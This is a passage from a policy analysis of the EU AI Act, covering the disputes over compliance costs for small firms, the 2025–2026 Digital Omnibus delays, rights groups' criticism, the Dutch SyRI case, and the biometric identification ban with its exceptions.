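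The €31 billion figure is much too high. CEPS explained that Mueller had probably applied its estimate of a 17 percent extra cost to all AI investment, although the main requirements covered only high-risk systems. CEPS assumed that these were 10 percent of the total, which would reduce the cost to about €3 billion. Even that is too high, because the 17 percent applies only to companies that don't already meet any of the requirements. Mueller answered that the affected sectors made up 35 percent of the economy, but the proposal covered only particular uses within those sectors. In education, for instance, it covered software that grades students or decides on admissions, but not software that draws up timetables.

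His figure for small firms is harder to dismiss. Most of it came from the quality management system that every provider of high-risk AI must have, meaning documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products. CEPS had estimated that a new system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up, plus €71,400 a year to maintain. The Commission left this cost out of its estimate. Its staff said most companies making AI systems already had a quality management system and that including the cost would be "misleading", according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021). A Commission official told Tech Monitor that a company starting from scratch would be a "truly exceptional case", because most of the companies affected were already subject to product-safety law.

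That is plausible for makers of medical devices but not for a start-up with a CV-screening tool, because recruitment software had never needed a product-safety check. For such a company, even the lowest estimate for a quality management system exceeds the Commission's assumed cost of developing an average AI system. The official also objected that the €400,000 referred to a company with 100 employees, not 50. But the support study's estimate of the first-year cost for a 50-person company with one product was €216,000 to €319,000, in a passage that the appliedAI Institute for Europe quotes. According to the study, the upfront cost could "effectively impose an entry barrier to the market".

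Voss quoted that warning in March 2022, when he asked for a substitute impact assessment. He weakened his case by writing that a quality management system costs "at least €400,000", when Mueller had given that figure as a maximum. But he was right that the Commission's estimate left out the investments that small firms would abandon because of the rules.

There is little evidence so far of such a deterrent effect. The appliedAI Institute for Europe found no difference in private funding between high-risk and other start-ups. But the high-risk rules don't apply yet, so investors may not have priced them in. The adopted Act gave small firms some of the help that Hahn and Linck asked for, including simpler technical documentation, lower fees and priority access to sandboxes.

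### Piled-up rules and the Digital Omnibus

Voss's last objection at the panel concerned the EU's digital laws as a whole. He said legislators list everything they want from algorithms and then pass a law demanding it, which leaves companies with many layers of rules. The recap ends there, without a reply from Gross.

More than four years later, the Commission accepted part of this criticism. On 19 November 2025 it published the Digital Omnibus on AI, a *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) to delay and simplify parts of the Act. Parliament approved the final text on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June. The resulting law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. Those rules now apply on these dates:

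| High-risk systems | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Listed sensitive uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The legislators explained that delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities had made the compliance burden "heavier than expected". Gross had promised streamlined requirements, but without standards small firms must interpret them alone. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). The first harmonised standard appeared in October 2026 and covers quality management systems, the most expensive item in the 2021 dispute, while the rest are still in development.

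Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says Brussels has only gained time. That is largely right for the maker of a CV-screening tool, who faces much the same requirements 16 months later. But the changes do give the maker one lasting advantage, because a tool put on the market before the rules apply can generally stay on sale without meeting them until its design changes significantly.

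The amendment changes more for manufacturers. It narrows the definition of a safety component, so that AI used only for convenience or to improve performance no longer counts. It lets the Commission limit requirements that duplicate those in product law. It also largely exempts machinery from the Act's direct requirements and requires the Commission to add matching ones to the machinery rules by August 2028. These changes address the overlap Voss had complained about, but they also qualify Gross's case for a single horizontal law, because machinery will now have the industry-specific AI rules he had wanted to avoid. Those rules will still be the same throughout the EU.

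## From September 2021 through 2022: answers on fundamental rights and biometrics

Companies had mostly complained that the proposal demanded too much, but digital-rights groups wanted stronger protections for people. In August 2021, European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of 45 organisations, sent the Commission a detailed submission, *European Commission adoption consultation* (2021). Access Now (2021), a member of the network, sent its own detailed submission that month. On 30 November, they and their allies published a joint statement, *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights* (2021), on behalf of 114 organisations. EDRi (2022) later put the number of signatories at 123.

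### What the rights groups objected to

All of them wanted a binding law, and EDRi praised the broad definition of AI. Their main complaint was that the Commission sorted AI into risk tiers in advance, although much of the risk depends on who uses a system and on whom. The lists were also rigid, especially the list of bans, which the Commission could not extend without a new law. The draft contained no criteria for deciding which risks were unacceptable.

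EDRi objected to letting most providers assess their own systems, because providers have a financial interest in passing and lack the expertise to judge effects on people's rights. The main exception was remote biometric identification, but EDRi found that even there a provider could skip the outside assessor by following harmonised standards.

The proposal gave users few duties, and Access Now pointed out that they had to assess a system's impact only where data-protection law already required it. The planned public database would show which high-risk systems were on the market, but not who was using them. A rejected job applicant, for example, could use it to look up CV-screening tools sold in the EU, but not to find out whether the employer had used one.

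The people affected by AI barely appeared in the draft. In their *Joint Opinion 5/2021* (2021), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data-protection authorities, had called this "a blind spot". The consumer federation BEUC, in *Regulating AI to protect the consumer* (2021), wanted people to be able to complain to an authority, go to court and claim compensation.

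### The Commission's answers to the Ombudsman

On 29 September 2021, fifteen Commission officials discussed many of these issues with staff of the European Ombudsman, who wanted to know how the law would work for public administrations. The Ombudsman's report lists the "Head of Unit, DG CNECT A2", Gross's post, but does not attribute any answer to a named person or post.

The Ombudsman's staff pointed out that people can't complain about an authority's use of AI if they don't know about it. The Commission's representatives agreed and said this was one of the reasons for the law, which "should fully empower citizens to make use of their rights". People could complain to market surveillance authorities or to bodies they already knew, such as data-protection authorities and ombudsmen.

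The draft contained no explicit right to complain. The representatives relied on the EU's general market surveillance rules, which require authorities to have procedures for following up complaints. Anyone could therefore report a suspected breach, and EDRi went too far when it wrote that people had no mechanism for alerting authorities. But the draft did not entitle a complainant to an investigation, a reply or a court review if the authority did not act.

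The representatives were also too optimistic about how people would learn that AI was involved. They said the "main guarantee" for citizens was the duty to inform people that they are dealing with AI. But that duty did not cover most high-risk systems, so people would have to be told that a shop's chatbot was AI, but not that an AI tool had ranked their job applications.

Their answer on access to documents was stronger. Each member state would publish a list of the bodies that protect fundamental rights, which could include ombudsmen. These bodies could request any documentation the law required, ask for joint testing of a system and receive reports of malfunctions that breached people's rights. If necessary, the competent authorities could examine the source code. These powers would give investigators much more evidence than an individual can usually obtain, if they had the staff to use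 it. According to the joint statement, the Commission expected national supervisory authorities to need between 1 and 25 full-time posts per country.

On discrimination, the representatives pointed to the requirements on data, bias checks and human oversight, and said providers would have to test accuracy across demographic groups. Providers would check compliance with these requirements before sale, and market surveillance authorities could intervene later. The bans and disclosure duties had no prior check, so authorities would enforce them only after the fact.

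These measures can catch a tool that wrongly rejects more women than men. EDRi objected that a technically sound tool can still deepen inequality, depending on where an organisation uses it.

The representatives undercut their other answers when they said that AI improved the accuracy of the EU's border databases, that they had received no complaints about its use in the Visa Information System, and that such tools were helping to improve fundamental rights. The absence of complaints is weak evidence because, as the Ombudsman's staff had just explained, travellers may not know that AI is involved. The draft also largely exempted AI that was put into use in these databases before the law began to apply or soon afterwards. The adopted Act instead gives such systems until the end of 2030 to comply.

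### A test case: the Dutch welfare-fraud system

The representatives gave the Ombudsman's staff three examples of public-sector AI that could lead to complaints. The best known was SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie), which the Dutch social affairs ministry developed in 2014. It searched several government databases to predict who was likely to commit benefit fraud, tax fraud or breaches of labour law. Human rights organisations objected that it disproportionately targeted poor neighbourhoods. In February 2020 a Dutch court stopped it because, according to the representatives, the government had not been transparent enough about how the algorithms worked.

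If the proposal had applied when the ministry launched SyRI, the system would almost certainly have counted as AI, because Annex I covered even simple statistical and rule-based methods. It is less clear whether the ban on social scoring would have applied. EDRi thought that fraud scores for a specific government purpose would generally fall outside the ban, unless the authority used data from one context in another or the consequences were disproportionate. SyRI did combine data from different contexts, so its opponents could have argued that the ban applied, but they might not have succeeded.

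SyRI would probably have been high-risk, because Annex III covered AI that authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits or to reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The ministry could have replied that SyRI only selected people for investigation and decided nothing itself.

The ministry would have been the provider because it had developed SyRI, and it would have had the same duties as the maker of a CV-screening tool. The most important of these duties for SyRI were to look for discriminatory effects, document how the model worked and make sure officials could overrule its results.

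A local authority running SyRI would have been the user. It would have had to follow the ministry's instructions, oversee the system, supply it with relevant data, suspend it if it threatened someone's rights, and use the ministry's documentation in any data-protection impact assessment the GDPR required.

But the proposal would not have required the ministry to tell residents that SyRI had flagged them, explain why, or justify searching one neighbourhood and not another. If officials run a model only in poor districts, they will find fraud only there, even if the model is perfectly accurate. The proposal also left open whether the state could combine all this information. That depended on data-protection law, equality law and the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The Dutch court based its ruling on the right to private life, so the ministry could have met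 every requirement in the proposal and still lost the case.

The proposal would still have helped with the opacity that troubled the court, because the ministry would have had to write documentation that a rights body could demand, though the residents and campaigners who sued could not. The same limit would have applied to the representatives' Spanish example, BOSCO, a program that checks applications for help with electricity bills. The campaign group Civio spent years trying to obtain its source code. The representatives said that a Spanish court had ordered publication, but the Supreme Court ruled in Civio's favour only in September 2025.

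### "Light but effective requirements"

On 30 September 2021, the morning after the Ombudsman meeting, Gross spoke to Parliament's special committee on AI. One slide deck under his name survives from that session, *Artificial intelligence, the EU data strategy and the Digital Compass* (2021). Only one slide covers the proposal, and on it he described the proposal's demands as "Light but effective requirements". The phrase suited an audience worried about competitiveness, but rights groups were more likely to ask who the requirements were light for, since the Commission had referred to "lighter user obligations" in its presentation to the Ombudsman.

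Most of his talk was about promoting AI. According to the European Parliament's *AIDA Working Paper on AI and the Data Strategy* (2021), he named data, computing infrastructure and skills as the preconditions for making the EU an AI hub. His slides gave targets for the decade, including 20 million digital specialists and 75 percent of EU companies using cloud services, AI or big data.

Members then turned to relations with the United States. In *Artificial intelligence and data strategy, MEPs discuss international cooperation*, Mangin reports that Jörgen Warborn, a Swedish conservative, regretted that the EU had not coordinated with Washington before drafting its law. A speaker identified as "The European Commission" replied that the EU could ideally set standards for international bodies to follow, and that "it is not a question of who is subordinate to whom". This was very probably Gross,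 because he is the only Commission official on the attendance list in the European Parliament's *Procès-verbal* (2021).

At a hearing later that morning, Sarah Chander of EDRi warned that promoting AI uptake should not be a policy goal in itself, because simply calling for more AI and more data could strengthen the dominance of large technology companies. Gross's session had already ended, and no reply from him is on record.

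Setting a target for the share of companies using AI, data or cloud services does treat adoption as a good in itself, because harmful uses count the same as helpful ones. But Chander's objection applied more to the Commission's wider digital strategy than to the proposal. Article 1 of the proposal, the European Commission's *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021), did not mention uptake. Legislators later moved further from her position. Article 1 of the adopted text, published in the Council of the European Union's *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2024), lists promoting the "uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence" as a purpose, alongside protecting health, safety and fundamental rights.

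Gross's only documented engagement in 2022 was a discussion in Brussels on 7 December. The European Internet Forum (2022) listed him with speakers from Philips, the software company ServiceNow and the Spanish government, but none from a rights group. The discussion took place under the Chatham House rule, which bars participants from revealing who said what, so his remarks are not on record.

### Can product-safety law protect fundamental rights?

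In October 2022, Gikay (2022), a law lecturer at Brunel University, wrote that critics had attacked the proposal mainly for not taking a fundamental-rights approach. Their argument starts from product-safety law, under which an engineer can test whether a toy contains toxic paint and get an answer that holds in every home. But whether facial recognition violates someone's rights depends on who is using it, for what purpose, and whether a less intrusive method would do. EDRi gave the example of a facial recognition system that meets every technical requirement and then enables mass surveillance in a shopping centre.

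Harmonised standards add a second problem. Access Now quoted the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, who called the European standards bodies arguably the most important actors in the draft. These bodies are private, civil society struggles to take part in them, and Parliament has no binding veto over their standards. A technical committee can decide how to measure the gap between a tool's error rates for men and women, but how large a gap the law should tolerate is a political question.

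Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius also warned that harmonisation could force member states to set aside national laws that protect people better.

The best reply is that the proposal was meant to add to rights law, not replace it. The Commission's representatives told the Ombudsman's staff that it would make existing equality law easier to apply, partly by creating records that could prove a breach. Courts usually act after the harm, and only if someone sues. A rejected job applicant can't inspect or correct a hiring tool's training data, but the provider can do both before the tool reaches thousands of employers. The EDPS's office had helped write the critical opinion of June 2021, but in March 2023 the EDPS "very much" welcomed the risk-based approach (EDPS, 2023).

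This reply works for flaws in the system itself, such as biased data. It works less well for SyRI or the shopping centre, where the main question is whether to use the system at all. Only the organisation deploying it can answer that before any harm occurs, and the proposal didn't require it to. The draft's main weakness was therefore that it added so little to product-safety law. The German civil-rights group Humanistische Union goes further in *Künstliche Intelligenz menschenrechtlich einhegen*, arguing that protecting rights and promoting the AI market necessarily conflict. They conflict when the best protection is a ban, but good documentation can serve both aims.

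### The biometric ban and its exceptions

In 2020, Gross told a parliamentary committee that the Commission had not ruled out any option on facial recognition, so a full ban was still possible. The proposal's ban was much narrower, applying only to live identification by law enforcement, with three exceptions. The EDPB and EDPS wanted a general ban on using AI to recognise people's features in public spaces, in any context, according to Digital Watch's *EU data protection bodies call for ban on use of AI*.

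EDRi's detailed criticism concerned four gaps:

- Police could run the same search on recorded footage, where they can combine images from many places and dates.
- Companies and other public bodies fell outside the ban. The Commission relied on the GDPR to restrain them, but EDRi considered its exemptions too wide.
- The exception for suspects drew on the list of crimes for the European Arrest Warrant, which includes non-violent ones such as forgery.
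- A judge or independent authority had to approve each use, but police could start without approval in an urgent case.

The case for exceptions is easy to understand when police are looking for an abducted child. EDRi replied that no such search is truly targeted, because a camera must scan every passer-by to find one face. That is correct, but a short search that deletes non-matches at once might still be proportionate to saving a life. EDRi's argument about infrastructure is harder to answer. To use the exceptions, police need cameras, software and databases ready in advance, and once these are in place, only the authorisation requirement prevents routine surveillance.

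Negotiators were under pressure both to tighten and to loosen the proposed ban on live biometric identification. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, supported the ban but found the exceptions too wide, according to Pirate Party member Patrick Breyer's website. Statewatch's *EU* (2021) reported that interior ministries wanted to let private companies run live identification systems for the police. In June 2023 Parliament voted for a ban without exceptions, but it accepted exceptions in the final talks.

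The adopted Act keeps all three exceptions with tighter conditions. It replaces the arrest-warrant list with a list of 16 crimes that includes murder, terrorism and environmental crime but not forgery. Police must assess the effect on fundamental rights before using a live system, and in an emergency they must request approval within 24 hours. Searches of recorded footage for a suspect remain lawful but generally need approval within 48 hours. Member states may set stricter rules. At a January 2024 briefing by the Science Media Center (2024), one expert called these minimum rules better than nothing.

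In the summer of 2025, Hesse became the first German state to use live facial recognition, around Frankfurt's main station. A Bundestag paper critical of the technology calls this a "Dammbruch", a bursting of the dam. Police there are building the infrastructure that EDRi had warned about, though one deployment doesn't prove that exceptions will become routine.

### What the adopted Act changed

The rights groups did better on other bans. The Act extends the ban on social scoring to private companies and the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities to people in a difficult social or economic situation. It also prohibits:

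- predicting whether someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits;
- building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or CCTV;
- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons;
- using biometric data to infer traits such as race, political opinions or sexual orientation.

These bans have applied since February 2025. They don't cover the profiling of migrants or emotion recognition by border guards, both of which the joint statement had called for banning. Adding a ban still requires a new law, but the 2026 amendment, which added bans on certain sexual imagery, took only about eight months from proposal to entry into force. So the lists are less rigid in practice than critics feared, at least when an issue has strong political support.

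The groups also won a fundamental-rights impact assessment, though a narrower one than they wanted. Parliament's 2023 text (as compiled by the law firm Taylor Wessing, 2023) required it for high-risk systems in a new Article 29a. In the adopted Act the duty falls mainly on public bodies, private firms providing public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance, so it doesn't cover a private employer with a CV-screening tool. A local authority using a system like SyRI would have to identify who might be harmed and how, and a summary would generally go into the public database.

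But that employer must tell applicants that it is using the tool. Applicants significantly affected by a decision can also ask for a clear explanation of the tool's role and the main reasons for the decision. This solves much of the problem that the Ombudsman's staff had raised, because people can find out that there is something to complain about. But these duties depend on the high-risk rules, so applicants are unlikely to benefit much before those rules apply in December 2027.

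The Act gives people only a limited right to complain. Since August 2026, anyone who has grounds to suspect a breach can complain to a market surveillance authority, which must take the complaint into account under its usual procedures. This largely writes into law what the Commission's representatives described in 2021. EDRi had also asked for a right to challenge the authority in court, as the GDPR allows, but the Act does not create one. Consumer organisations can bring collective actions over breaches, which partly meets BEUC's demand.

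Self-assessment survived almost unchanged. Providers of recruitment, education and welfare systems still assess their own compliance, and biometric providers can still avoid an outside assessor by following harmonised standards. Article 6(3) also lets providers decide for themselves whether a system for a listed use is exempt from the high-risk requirements. But they cannot use this exemption for systems that profile people, which excludes SyRI and most CV-screening tools.
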